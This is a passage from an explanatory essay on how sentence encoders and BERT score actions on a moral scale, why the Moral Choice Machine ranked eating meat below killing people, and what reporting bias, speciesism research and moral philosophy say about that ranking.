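In their preprint, Schramowski and colleagues also tried to score actions without using answers. They put each of 65 actions, such as "hug", "murder" and "travel", into the ten question templates and averaged the ten embeddings, which made each action one point in the encoder's 512-dimensional space. They then used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the line along which these points spread out most. This line is the moral direction, and an action's position along it is its score.

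An invented example with two dimensions shows the calculation. The coordinates below are already centred, which means that PCA has subtracted the average of all the points:

| Action | First number | Second number | Position along the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill | 11 | 2 | 10 |
| Torture | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Thank | −5 | −10 | −10 |
| Hug | −11 | −2 | −10 |

PCA finds the arrow w of length 1 that makes the average of (w · x)² over all the points x as large as possible. Here that arrow is (0.8, 0.6). The position of "kill" along it is 0.8 × 11 + 0.6 × 2 = 10, and the average squared position of all the points is 100. The average is 73 along the horizontal axis and 52 along the vertical axis, which add up to a total spread of 125, so the first component explains 80% of the spread. A new action at (3, 6), perhaps "shout", would have the position 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 6 = 6, towards the bad end but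 short of "kill".

PCA receives no labels, so it cannot determine which end of the line is bad. It would find the same line if someone swapped the names of all the actions. The researchers have to interpret the result, and in the preprint higher scores are worse.

The table compares the two readouts of the Universal Sentence Encoder. The last column uses the moral direction with Sentence-BERT, a newer encoder built on BERT. The scales differ, so scores can be compared only within a column.

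| Action | Questions and answers (lower is worse) | Moral direction, same encoder (higher is worse) | Moral direction, Sentence-BERT (higher is worse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill people | −0.047 | 0.392 | 8.95 |
| Harm people | −0.058 | 0.376 | 7.30 |
| Trust a machine | −0.058 | 0.188 | −0.94 |
| Eat meat | −0.049 | 0.107 | 4.08 |
| Kill time | +0.009 | 0.010 | −2.32 |
| Have fun | +0.025 | −0.138 | −3.78 |

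With the original readout, eating meat scored worse than killing people by 0.002, or 2% of the range between the highest and lowest phrases. Along the moral direction, killing people scores worse, by 34% of the range there. Both results come from the same encoder and training text, so neither of these can have forced the original ranking. The embeddings contained a large difference between killing people and eating meat, but comparing them with "yes" and "no" answers had missed it.

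Improving the encoder without changing the readout didn't fix the rankings. When Schramowski and colleagues used Sentence-BERT with the old questions and answers, the correlation between moral scores and WEAT values for the hundred verbs rose from 0.73 to 0.88. But the lowest-scoring phrase was "waste time", followed by "trust strangers" and "blame the media", and "kill people" was not among the ten lowest. Among single verbs, the bottom ten included "disarticulate", "disorganise" and "miscount" but not "murder". The negative prefixes may have lowered these verbs' scores, because the readout contrasts "yes" with "no" and "not". Switching the readout to the moral direction made killing people the lowest-scoring phrase in the list. The gap between it and eating meat was a third of the full range, almost the same as with the older encoder.

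### The choice of verbs

Part of the improvement comes from the researchers' choice of actions. PCA finds the direction in which its input points vary most, and they gave it 24 friendly actions, 24 mostly harmful ones and 17 others such as "eat", "lie" and "marry". That direction is therefore likely to run from friendly to harmful. The list also includes "kill" and "murder", so "kill people" unsurprisingly lies far out on the resulting line. The original readout had no comparable guidance that killing and hugging belong at opposite ends.

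However, the direction also generalizes beyond those verbs. With the Universal Sentence Encoder, "kill" scores 0.326, while "kill time", which was not in the list, scores 0.010, close to the middle.

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, tested how much the selection matters for BERT. They replaced their verbs with random draws from the thousand most common English verbs and compared the resulting scores with people's answers to moral questions. The original selection gave a correlation of 0.78, while three random sets gave 0.64, 0.60 and −0.01. The set that failed completely contains "kill", so one morally charged verb is not enough. The two moderate results suggest that a contrast between good and bad is prominent enough in BERT to appear sometimes even when the verbs are chosen at random. A different set of approved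 and disapproved verbs, with no overlap, gave a direction that correlated with the original one at 0.92. Choosing clearly good and clearly bad actions therefore matters much more than which ones are chosen.

The Universal Sentence Encoder has a much weaker moral direction than BERT. Its first component explains 12% of the spread among the chosen verbs and its second 8%, and the researchers say they could not find a single clear direction. BERT's first component explains 26%, and even for random verbs it explains 14% to 15%. The weakness of the encoder's direction makes the reversal of the meat ranking more striking in one way, since even a poor direction produced it, but it also means that the exact figures of 0.392 and 0.107 deserve little trust.

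The mix of questions matters little with this readout. In the 2021 paper, Schramowski and colleagues scored actions along BERT's direction as the single question that people had answered, as an average over the ten templates, and as bare phrases with no question. The correlation with people's answers was about the same each time. That makes the ten questions a less likely cause than the answers, although all three tests used a direction computed from the ten templates.

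### Rankings that remain odd

The moral direction produces its own counterintuitive rankings. With Sentence-BERT, it rates harming animals (7.90) as worse than harming people (7.30), bullying (6.37) as worse than rape (6.23), and travelling to Germany (3.00) as slightly worse than lying to one's husband (2.98). The researchers suggest that the Germany score may come from historical material in Wikipedia. Eating dirt and divorcing one's wife both rank as worse than attacking.

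The Universal Sentence Encoder avoids these three reversals but has others. It rates stealing (0.285) as worse than rape (0.259), blaming (0.206) as worse than torture (0.170), and trusting one's friends as worse than lying to a friend. "Be moral" scores 0.217, worse than "be a bad person" (0.153) and almost as bad as stealing money.

Most of these gaps are small. The one between bullying and rape is about 1% of the range of Sentence-BERT's phrase scores, but even a tie would be a serious error if the score is supposed to measure severity. The direction separates "thank" from "murder" well because verbs like these determined it. PCA used no information about whether rape is worse than bullying, so there is no particular reason to expect the direction to rank them correctly.

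A single scale may also be too simple to represent morality. In *Morality is Non-Binary*, Park, Liscio and Murukannaiah (2024) criticise the practice of scoring text from right to wrong. They prefer a theory that divides morality into five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. A single scale has to rank disgust at eating dirt and the breach of loyalty in a divorce alongside violence, and it isn't obvious how to compare them. Park and colleagues trained sentence embeddings on about 35,000 tweets to see whether the five concerns would separate. They found clear clusters when they used human labels, but no distinct clusters without them. So finer moral distinctions seem to need human labels, even though a rough contrast between good and bad can emerge from text and a well-chosen list of verbs.

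Asking BERT directly does not measure severity either. In the 2021 paper, Schramowski and colleagues had it complete sentences of the form "Killing people is a … behaviour". Its first choice for killing people was "criminal", and for eating meat it was "common", then "dangerous". This is a sensible contrast, but BERT gave "criminal" a higher probability for stealing money than for killing people. The probability measures how well the word fits, and "criminal" fits theft very well, but this has little to do with how serious the crime is.

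### Comparison with people's answers

Unlike the original readout, the moral direction has been compared with human judgements of the same actions. Schramowski and colleagues asked 29 students in Darmstadt 117 questions, such as "Should I steal money?", and allowed only yes or no answers. Of the questions, 23 were about single verbs, 82 added some context, and 12 used "be", "become" or "have". The researchers then put the same questions to crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. After removing those who failed control questions or nearly always gave the same answer, they kept the answers of 234 people from ten countries, few of them from Africa or Oceania.

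The human score for an action is the share of people who answered yes, rescaled so that 1 means everyone and −1 means no one. BERT's scores along the moral direction correlated with the students' answers at 0.78 and with the crowdworkers' at 0.79. These correlations are better evidence than the old correlation of 0.73 with WEAT values because they involve people and because the questions included many actions between the extremes. The moral direction also scored the acceptable statement higher in 84% of 966 pairs from an existing collection. One pair contrasted shooting at a paper target with shooting at a person.

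Both tests leave severity out. In each pair one statement is acceptable and the other is not, so the test asks for a verdict. In the surveys, the share of yes answers measures agreement. The table shows some of the results, with BERT's scores rescaled so that killing people is −1 and lower is worse in every column:

| Action | BERT's moral direction | Students | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
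| Harming animals | −1.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Harming people | −0.9 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Stealing money | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Eating humans | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.7 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

All 29 students said no to killing people and no to stealing money, so the two actions have the same human score, though the students surely didn't think them equally bad. A model that ranked the two actions equally would match the students' answers perfectly on this point, and BERT loses accuracy by ranking killing below stealing. The students' score of 0.0 for eating meat means that half of them said yes and half said no. It doesn't show that any of them thought eating meat was moderately wrong. Some may have been thinking about their health, since "Should I eat meat?" doesn't specify a moral reason.

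The scores for meat also show that the correction was limited. The new readout moved killing people to the bottom, where almost everyone would put it, but still rated eating meat as wrong. BERT scores eating meat at −0.6, only slightly better than eating humans, while about 90% of the crowdworkers answered yes to it. No other action in the published comparison has a larger gap between BERT and the crowdworkers.

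The surveys also could not confirm the order of those wrongs. The published comparison has twelve actions that at least four fifths of the crowdworkers rejected, from helping a thief to killing people. Their human scores all lie between −0.8 and −0.6, meaning about 10% to 20% of people said yes. It is hard to believe that one person in ten sincerely thinks one should kill people, so some of these answers are probably mistakes or jokes, and a few of those could reorder the whole group. BERT's scores for the same twelve actions range from −1.0 to −0.2. The researchers would have had to ask people how wrong each action is to find out whether BERT's order is right.

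## What written text records about right and wrong

Changing the readout moved killing people to the bottom of the list, but BERT still rated eating meat as almost as bad as eating humans. Some of the remaining error may come from the text. Even a perfect readout would recover only what people wrote, which isn't the same as what they believe. Writers leave out what everyone takes for granted, and they repeat the prejudices of their time. A large corpus also mixes writers from periods and cultures that disagree about right and wrong.

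### What goes without saying

Reporting bias is the gap between how often people write about something and how common, certain or important it is. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, described it as a problem for programs that learn facts about the world by counting statements. Such programs assume that whatever people write often is probably true or typical. The counts below come from about a trillion words of web text, collected around 2006:

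| Word or phrase | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| murdered | 2,843,529 |
| breathed | 725,034 |
| hugged | 610,040 |
| was late | 368,922 |
| was on time | 23,997 |

A program that judged how often things happen by how often web text mentions them would conclude that people murder about four times as often as they breathe. Gordon and Van Durme explain this with the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Writers therefore mention that a man has one leg but not that he has two. They also prefer interesting subjects. In the United States in 2006, there was one motorcycle crash for every 122,000 miles travelled and one plane crash for every 80 million, but web text mentions plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

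Moral beliefs may be subject to the same bias. People often write about murders but seldom write that killing is wrong, because readers already know it. When they do discuss whether killing is permissible, they tend to choose cases where the answer is in doubt, such as self-defence, war or euthanasia. Most people think eating meat is fine and see no reason to write so, which means that most writing on the subject comes from people who object and people who reply to them. Explicit moral writing would then overrepresent both objections to eating meat and exceptions to the rule against killing.

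Suppose, as an invented example, that 95 out of 100 writers accept eating meat and each writes one sentence saying so, while the other five object and write 50 sentences each. That makes 95 approving sentences and 250 condemning ones, so 72% of the sentences condemn eating meat even though only 5% of the writers do. Suppose also that all 100 writers think killing is wrong, but 60% of their sentences about its morality defend an exception and only 40% condemn it. A readout that measured the share of condemning sentences perfectly would rank eating meat as worse than killing.

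For the Moral Choice Machine, this is only a hypothesis, because the encoder's training text is not public. The scores partly fit it. Torturing prisoners, which some people defend in print, scored better than torturing a friend, which nobody defends. But harming people had one of the lowest scores, although it is as obviously wrong as killing, and eating bread scored badly, although it causes little moral controversy.

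Text can also reflect beliefs that nobody states. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs, and that "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break. Similarly, "he got away with murder" makes sense only if murder deserves punishment. A model that picked up enough of these clues could learn that killing is wrong even if nobody stated it in the text.

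### Whether language models overcome the bias

Language models generalize from text instead of just counting statements, so they might fill in what writers leave out. Shwartz and Choi (2020) found in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* that they partly do. The models were better at judging how plausible common but unspoken things are, but they overestimated the plausibility of very rare things, amplifying the bias already in their training text.

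Colours are a convenient test of reporting bias because people agree on what colour a banana is. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that writers mention an object's colour less often if it has only one typical colour. Writers may also be less likely to call an act wrong if everyone condemns it, since calling a murder "wrong" adds as little as calling a banana "yellow". In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022), Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues asked much larger models, including GPT-3 and PaLM, for the typical colours of objects. They concluded that very large models can overcome some types of reporting bias from text alone. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) argues more cautiously that the bias still makes it harder for a model to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

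Researchers can also write the missing knowledge down. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) reports that large collections of common-sense statements solved the problem for text, but that it also appears in the captions used to train models on images. For morality, such a collection would contain statements like "killing people is wrong", and Delphi's training examples are close to that. The Universal Sentence Encoder is older and much smaller than the models that did well on colours, so reporting bias is a more plausible explanation for its scores than for those of a current chatbot. None of these tests was about morality, though.

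### Retraining the encoder on other texts

Schramowski and colleagues took the transformer version of the encoder, already trained on modern web text, and trained it further on seven sets of texts with known contents. They trained it for a million steps on predicting the sentences before and after a given sentence, and for another million on a classification task with labelled examples. They then asked the ten questions again and ranked the actions from best to worst.

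The article gives the number of actions as 127, although the ranks in its tables fit a list of 125. In this selection, rank 1 is best:

| Texts | Sentences | Kill people | Steal money | Kill time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, 1987 | 106,892 | 107 | 102 | 51 |
| News, 1996–97 | 11,693,568 | 123 | 122 | 76 |
| News, 2008–09 | 12,058,204 | 84 | 101 | 1 |
| Religious texts and constitutions | 167,737 | 67 | 110 | 16 |
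| Books, 1510–1699 | 1,443,643 | 75 | 103 | 63 |
| Books, 1700–1799 | 3,405,165 | 98 | 104 | 79 |
| Books, 1800–1899 | 230,618,836 | 122 | 112 | 24 |

The article describes killing people and stealing money as "extreme negative" in all the texts. That description fits stealing money, which always ranks in roughly the worst fifth. Killing people is near the bottom only in the 1996–97 news and the nineteenth-century books, and it is close to the middle in the religious and constitutional texts. In four of the seven rankings, stealing money ranks as worse than killing people. However, killing people ranks below killing time in all seven.

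The meat ranking often holds across different texts too. The article lists the five worst actions for each set of texts, which allows a comparison of meat with killing in six of them. Eating animal products is among the five worst, and ranks worse than killing people, in the 2008–09 news and in both sets of books from before 1800. Eating meat is among the five worst in the religious and constitutional texts. Killing people ranks worse than both only in the 1996–97 news and the nineteenth-century books. So the strange order does not depend on one corpus, although all seven versions share the same earlier training and readout.

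Changes in moral opinion can't easily explain the shifts in ranking. The two larger sets of news are about the same size and only twelve years apart, but "killing people" moves from 123rd to 84th between them. Few people are likely to have become more tolerant of killing in that time. Retraining the model a second time on the same news would show how much of the movement is due to chance.

The religious and constitutional texts also count somewhat against the reporting bias hypothesis. They include the Bible, whose Ten Commandments explicitly forbid killing, but killing people has its best rank in these texts. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because one commandment is a tiny part of 167,737 sentences and scripture describes many killings. But it suggests that an explicit statement of a norm in a corpus may not affect the score much. The lowest-ranked action in these texts is going to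 sleep, and "be moral" is fifth from the bottom.

### Scores for things the texts never mention

Some rankings that look like moral history may have another cause. Divorcing one's wife is 28th in the eighteenth-century books and 123rd in the nineteenth-century ones, where three phrases about divorce take the last three places, below killing people. This drop may not reflect Victorian disapproval, because divorcing one's wife is also 123rd in the 1987 news, a corpus in which the word "divorce" never occurs.

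Schramowski and colleagues mark such cases with asterisks. One asterisk means the verb and the rest of the phrase never occur together within two consecutive sentences, and two mean the verb never occurs at all. The article lists the five best and five worst actions for each set of texts. Of these 70 scores, 17 have an asterisk, including seven of the ten for the 1987 news. Travelling to Germany is the second-best action in the religious and constitutional texts, although "travel" and "Germany" never occur together there.

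The encoder can score these phrases because it produces an embedding for any sentence. Retraining adjusts the weights it uses to do so, and all sentences share those weights, so the score of a phrase that is missing from the new texts can change too. That score partly reflects the earlier training and is partly a side effect of learning about other things. Readers can't tell from the number alone whether a score has evidence behind it. The researchers acknowledge that scores change "regardless of the presence and the lack of occurrences" and leave the mechanism to future work.

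The nineteenth-century books have about 2,000 times as many sentences as the 1987 news, but the encoder was retrained for the same number of steps on each. If each step used the same number of sentences, the encoder saw each news sentence about 2,000 times as often as each sentence from the books. This may also explain some of the differences between the rankings.

Even phrases that occur in the texts can get absurd scores. In the books from 1510 to 1699, "torture my friend" is the third-best action, just behind "torture myself" and ahead of "greet my enemy", and neither torture phrase has an asterisk. Writers of the period may have used "torture" for the pains of love, or an encoder trained on modern English may have processed the old spelling incorrectly. Going to church ranks 110th in the same books, although churchgoing was then a legal duty in England. These scores are therefore misleading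 evidence of how people of the period valued friendship and religion.

### Farmed animals in text

Everyday language reflects speciesism, which means giving some beings unjustifiably worse treatment or consideration because of their species. *Speciesism in everyday language* (Leach, Kitchin and colleagues, 2022) examined embeddings built from billions of words of conversation, film, books and web text. Words for concern and value were closer to words for humans than to words for many other animals, and closer to words for pets than to words for most other animals. This is the opposite of the concern for animals people eat that one would expect in ordinary text if the Moral Choice Machine had absorbed a vegetarian outlook.

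In *Speciesist bias in AI*, Hagendorff, Bossert and colleagues (2022) used word embeddings from Google News, Wikipedia and Twitter to measure how close 20 positive adjectives, such as "charming" and "friendly", were to six words for humans, six for farmed animals and six for other animals. The words for humans were closest to the adjectives, followed by those for animals such as dogs and parrots, and then by those for cows, pigs and chickens. In a separate set of embeddings, farmed animals were mostly associated with words like "ugly" and "hate", and pets with "cute" and "love".

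Language models have learned similar associations. In *Speciesist Language and Nonhuman Animal Bias in English Masked Language Models*, Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2022) had BERT and three related models complete sentences such as "This is a pig which is …" and "She is a pig who is …". They looked for words that became much more likely when the sentence treated the animal as an object. For BERT, these included "slaughtered" for chickens, pigs and turkeys. For RoBERTa, a similar model, they included "harvested" for chickens and pigs.

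The same researchers also traced the models' pronoun choices back to text. They counted how often writers use "that" or "which" instead of "who" for an animal, and found that the object pronouns were about twice as common. The more often writers used them for a particular animal, the more the models favoured them too, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.81. Pronoun choice is weak evidence of a moral attitude, but this kind of link between text and model is missing for the meat score. Some of their other predictions failed. BERT and RoBERTa also leaned towards object pronouns for dogs and cats, and in three of the four models negative words were more common in the sentences that treated animals as persons. The word list they used to identify negative words may be partly to blame, because it counts "killed" as negative but "slaughtered" as neutral.

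Explicit moral judgements also treat meat as normal. Takeshita and Rzepka (2024), in *Speciesism in Natural Language Processing Research*, searched a collection of 21,795 everyday actions labelled for whether they are wrong and found 864 that mention an animal or a meat. One of the researchers, who studies animal ethics, classed 163 of these as speciesist, including a meal of chicken liver and chianti that the collection labels permissible. Delphi, a model trained on this collection among others, rated 157 of the 163 acceptable. Hagendorff and colleagues report that Delphi rated killing a cat wrong but killing a pig okay, even if the pig had lived "a miserable life in a factory farm". According to *Speciesism in AI* (2025), more recent models still devalue farmed animals.

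A model that had learned the prevailing attitude from text like this would approve of eating meat. The Moral Choice Machine's low score for eating meat could come from either concern for animals or contempt for them. Its readout partly measures valence, so the score could fall just because the encoder associates meat with slaughter and with animals that people call ugly. Nobody has tested this explanation on the Universal Sentence Encoder.

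These findings also make the reporting bias hypothesis harder to defend. Most writing about meat is presumably recipes, restaurant reviews and farming news, not moral argument. For the hypothesis to hold, the moral arguments would have to affect the score more than this much larger body of text does. They might, since a question like "Is it okay to eat meat?" resembles the start of a forum debate more than a line from a recipe. One could test this by removing the debates about meat from a public corpus, retraining an encoder and seeing whether the score rises. The Darmstadt group proposes similar experiments, in which researchers remove or add text.

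Calling the low status of farmed animals in text a prejudice is a moral judgment. Hagendorff and colleagues, who include the philosopher Peter Singer, accept that language models reproduce what most people think. They call this a bias because they believe that similar interests deserve equal consideration in any species, and because they want models to represent "the world as it should be". Someone who rejects equal consideration could accept all their measurements and see no fault in the text. A prejudice can also go unchallenged because relevant facts are left out. Hagendorff and colleagues note that popular image collections mostly show pigs and chickens outdoors, while the great majority live in crowded factory farms, which few outsiders can photograph.

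### Mixing periods and cultures

A corpus can produce a ranking that none of its writers would accept, even if every one of them is sensible and leaves nothing out. Imagine a corpus with 100 sentences about eating meat and 100 about killing people, drawn from an animal rights forum and a military history archive. The table gives the average severity that each group's sentences express, from 0 for harmless to −10 for the worst possible act:

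| Action | Animal rights forum | Military history archive | Whole corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating meat | −6 (90 sentences) | 0 (10 sentences) | −5.4 |
| Killing people | −9 (10 sentences) | −3 (90 sentences) | −3.6 |

Both groups rate killing people three points worse than eating meat. Across the whole corpus, though, eating meat averages 1.8 points worse, because most sentences about meat come from the stricter group and most sentences about killing come from the more lenient one. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. A readout that averaged the corpus without error would still give the wrong order.

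Real collections are mixed in this way. The religious and constitutional texts combine the Bible, the Quran, the Book of Mormon and Buddhist scripture with the constitutions of 193 countries, so the ranking they produce doesn't reflect any one religion or legal system. The encoder's original training text also mixed genres, and Gordon and Van Durme expect reporting bias to differ between genres. Sports pages, for example, report more matches than crimes. Adding more text from the same sources wouldn't help, because the proportions would stay the same. Scoring each source separately would remove the reversal in the example, but only if each source contained enough writing about both actions.

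## When a counterintuitive ranking is a mistake

The encoder, the readout and the training text help explain how the Moral Choice Machine could have ranked eating meat below killing people. None of this proves the ranking false, since a bad method sometimes gives a correct answer. Almost everyone finds the ranking absurd, which makes it counterintuitive, but it is false only if the acts are not in that order. *Dialogues on Ethical Vegetarianism* (Huemer, 2018) illustrates the difference with a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick. Most people guess that folding it in half fifty times would make it less than a hundred feet thick, but it would be over 17 million miles thick.

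When people find a ranking absurd, their reaction is evidence against it only if they would probably react differently if the ranking were true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people find 95% of false rankings absurd but only 5% of true ones. Their reaction then multiplies the odds that the ranking is false by 95/5 = 19. If a bias made them find 90% of true rankings absurd too, the same reaction would be very weak evidence, because it would multiply the odds by only 95/90, or about 1.06.

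Calling a ranking a mistake assumes that moral claims can be true or false. Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, leaves that question open because it is too big for a short reply. Huemer's vegetarian student answers that the case against eating meat doesn't depend on objective moral truths any more than other moral arguments do. A juror who doubts that moral facts exist would still award damages to someone whose car a stranger had smashed for fun.

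### The case against eating meat

Peter Singer starts from the principle that similar interests deserve equal consideration in any species. In *Animal Liberation*, a page of answers to common questions, Singer (2010) writes that the same pain is as bad in a mouse as in a person. Infants and some people with severe cognitive disabilities reason no better than pigs, yet hardly anyone thinks it permissible to farm these humans. This is a problem for the usual reply to Singer, that humans are rational and animals are not. Norcross (2004) adds in *Puppies, Pigs, and People* that a being that cannot reason about morality cannot have duties, but others can still have duties towards it because it can suffer.

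Norcross also has an argument that starts from a judgement most meat-eaters share. A man called Fred has lost the ability to enjoy chocolate after a car accident. The hormone he lacks forms in the brains of puppies that have suffered severely for months, so he keeps 26 of them in tiny cages in his basement, mutilates them without anaesthetic and butchers them at 26 weeks. Each puppy supplies him for a week. He takes no pleasure in their pain and would gladly use another method if there were one. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

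1. If it is wrong to torture puppies for the pleasure of taste, it is wrong to support factory farming.
2. It is wrong to torture puppies for the pleasure of taste.
3. Therefore it is wrong to support factory farming.

Norcross defends the first premise by rejecting possible relevant differences between Fred and a shopper who knows how farms treat animals. Fred tortures the puppies himself, but he would be no better if he hired someone to do it. People care more about puppies than about chickens, but Fred's conduct would be just as bad in a country where they didn't.

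A more serious possible difference is that the meat industry is too big for one shopper to affect. Norcross replies by supposing that each American chicken-eater consumes 25 chickens a year, and that the industry cuts production only when 10,000 people give up chicken. One person who gives it up then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering a cut of 250,000 chickens a year. That is an expected cut of 25 chickens a year, the same number that person would have eaten. Huemer cites economists' estimates that buying one pound less meat reduces production by an average of 0.68 pounds for beef, 0.74 for pork and 0.76 for chicken. The effect is less than a full pound because prices fall and other people buy more.

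The Prindle Institute's *Why It's OK To Buy that Steak* objects that a good case for changing a society's diet need not make an individual purchase wrong. That is logically true, but for anyone who judges acts by their expected consequences, the average effect of a purchase is a reason against making it. For everyone else, Huemer compares buying meat to buying from a car dealer who murders people for their cars, which seems wrong even if the car's owner is already dead.

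Huemer's own argument needs only the premise that it is wrong to cause a great deal of suffering for a minor benefit. Farms slaughter about 74 billion land animals a year, or 83 billion according to the 2025 edition of the *Dialogues*. At either figure, the industry would be a terrible wrong even if an animal's suffering mattered only a thousandth as much as a person's.

A person who is surer that supporting factory farming is fine than that torturing puppies is wrong can also reverse Norcross's argument and reject its second premise. An article by the Prindle Institute argues similarly that eating dogs is as permissible as eating cows. That is easier to accept than what Fred does in his basement, since one can eat a dog without having tortured it. Cato Unbound's *The Conscience of an Omnivore* (2020) denies that eating meat is wrong at all and objects to comparing the treatment of animals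 with the treatment of people. But rejecting equality between species is not enough to defend factory farming. Huemer's argument would still work if animal suffering had a thousandth of the weight of human suffering, so a defender has to claim that animal suffering hardly matters at all.

The argument is much weaker against eating meat in itself. Huemer's vegetarian student would eat a chicken to avoid starving, happily eats mussels because they have no brain, and hasn't decided about meat from humane farms.

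### What these philosophers say about killing people

None of the three argues that eating a meal of meat is worse than killing a person. Norcross compares meat-eaters with a man who tortures puppies, but never ranks either against a murderer. Equal consideration of interests doesn't make all killing equally bad, because a person may have more to lose than an animal. *Utilitarianism and the Harm of Killing* notes that some utilitarians, including Singer, apply the principle very differently to killing than to suffering. In his 2011 replies, Singer holds that painlessly killing an animal with some sense of its future is wrong, but less wrong than killing a being with a clearer and longer view of its own future.

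Huemer's student says that if a car's brakes fail and it will hit either a child or a pig, the driver should hit the pig. The student would also choose to hit ten pigs over the child, but doesn't know about a hundred. The student says human lives are more valuable because they can contain friendship, understanding and great achievements. A pleasant meal involves none of these, so the value of these things doesn't justify a pig's suffering.

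The student in the dialogues claims that there is no more doubt about the wrongness of eating meat than about the wrongness of killing people for money. This claim doesn't support the machine's ranking, because it is about how certain we can be that each act is wrong, not how wrong each act is. Someone can be equally sure that two acts are wrong and still think one is far worse.

The severity of an act also differs from how much the person who does it is to blame. A reviewer on Econlib complains that Huemer's view condemns almost everyone as "moral monsters". Abbate argues in *Meat Eating and Responsibility* that people who buy factory-farmed meat do wrong but have a partial excuse, because they act out of habit and under social pressure, whereas someone who tortures puppies defies both. If that's right, a person could do something very harmful and not be a monster.

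### One meal, a lifetime and an industry

The phrase "eat meat" could refer to one meal, a lifetime of meals or everything the industry does. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. It uses Huemer's figures for the animals:

- An American eats about 2,400 land animals in a lifetime, in about 40,000 meals if half of all meals contain meat.
- The average farmed animal lives for about 45 days, because most are chickens.
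- Eating one animal fewer reduces production by 0.76 animals, the estimate for chicken.

One meal therefore adds 2,400/40,000 × 45 × 0.76 = 2.05 days of life on a factory farm. The person killed is 39 and would have lived to 79, the American life expectancy that Huemer uses, so the victim loses 40 years. The two can be compared on the assumption that a day of suffering on a factory farm would be as bad for a person as losing a day of life.

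The table uses two moral weights. Equal weight follows Singer's view of pain. The weight of 1/1,000 comes from Huemer, who chose it to show that the argument holds even with a very low weight and did not estimate it from evidence.

| What happens | Days on a factory farm | Human equivalent at equal weight | Human equivalent at a weight of 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One meal of meat | 2.05 | 2.05 days | 3 minutes |
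| A lifetime of meat | 82,080 | 225 years | 82 days |
| The whole industry for a year | 3.3 trillion | 9.1 billion years | 9.1 million years |
| Killing one person | none | 40 years | 40 years |

At equal weight, the killing is about 7,100 times as bad as the meal. An animal's suffering would have to matter 7,100 times as much as a person's to reverse that order, which nobody believes. Even if a day on a farm were ten times as bad as losing a day of life, the weight would still have to be about 710. The industry is far worse than one killing in both columns. Only the result for a lifetime depends on the weight. The lifetime is worse than the killing at equal weight and much less bad at 1/1,000. They are equal at a weight of 14,600/82,080, or about 18%.

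The calculation leaves out the animals' deaths, the grief of the victim's family and the fear that murders spread. It also treats killing as a quantity of lost time. Someone who thinks that murder violates a right, and that no amount of suffering elsewhere can equal that violation, would reject the conversion. Even people who add up harms disagree about how to do it. In *Animal Rights and the Wrongness of Killing*, Allan (2015) proposes making the seriousness of a killing proportional to the victim's level of sentience, partly because it is hard to weigh many killings of simpler animals against one human killing with standard utilitarian formulas.

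The most charitable reading of the machine's ranking is that it compares all meat-eating with all killing of people. On this reading, the ranking has a serious defender in Huemer's student, who calls factory farming a reasonable candidate for the world's worst problem, even compared with war. But the machine's questions include "Should I …?" and "May I …?", which are about what one person does, and the ranking is wrong about a single meal on any plausible weighting of animals' interests.

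### Whether intuitions are evidence

Most people would reject the ranking without doing any arithmetic. The philosopher G. E. Moore defended this kind of response against sceptics who argued that nobody knows anything about the external world. He was surer that he had hands than of any premise in the sceptics' arguments, so he concluded that one of the premises must be false. Huemer's meat-eating student tries the same argument against vegetarianism. Such arguments are most persuasive when they start from considered judgements, which people make carefully, with the relevant information and without an obvious source of distortion.

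Critics of common opinion need such judgements too. Norcross's argument depends on the reader's horror at Fred. Harman (2015) points out in *Is It Reasonable to Rely on Intuition in Ethics* that Singer's argument for giving to famine relief relies on the judgement that someone who passes a drowning child should save it, even if it means muddying a suit. Cameron (2014) concludes that any successful account of moral knowledge must use intuitions to some extent but treat them as fallible.

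Singer has long opposed testing moral theories against intuitions, a practice that *On the Appeal to Intuitions in Ethics* calls "evidently erroneous". *Ethics and Intuitions* (Singer, 2005) adds evidence from psychology. Jonathan Haidt told people about a brother and sister who have sex once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people quickly said this was wrong. They mentioned inbreeding or emotional harm, then remembered that the story ruled out both, but stuck to their judgement. Many ended up saying they couldn't explain why it was wrong but just knew it was.

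Joshua Greene studied two cases about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. Most people would throw a switch to divert it towards one person, but would not push a large stranger off a footbridge to stop it. Greene found more activity in brain areas linked to emotion when people considered "personal" violations such as pushing. The few who approved of pushing took longer to decide. Singer argues that people evolved a strong reaction to pushing and none to switches because, for most of human evolution, they could kill only at close range. He sees no moral importance in whether a way of killing became possible a million years ago or two hundred years ago. This is a debunking argument, which undermines a belief by tracing it to a cause that would have produced it even if it were false.

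History supports the same suspicion. Thomas Jefferson opposed slavery in his philosophy but owned slaves, and Huemer attributes this to a society that accepted the practice. His student says it would be surprising if today's society were the first without serious moral flaws. The student also lists biases that could lead people to accept meat-eating. People tend to approve of what their neighbours do and what benefits themselves. They empathise less with other species, and their feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of victims.

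There are several replies to Singer. *The Epistemology of Ethical Intuitions* mentions James Woodward and John Allman's view that emotional intuitions are harmless short-cuts. A quick reaction against pushing people off bridges might reflect long experience of how such acts turn out. Hauskeller (2015), in *Peter Singer on Ethics and Intuitions*, says Singer's argument follows a pattern common among ethicists with utilitarian leanings, who cite one science or another to show that ordinary convictions are unfounded. Singer himself accepts that Greene's preliminary data cannot prove any moral view right or wrong without further moral argument.

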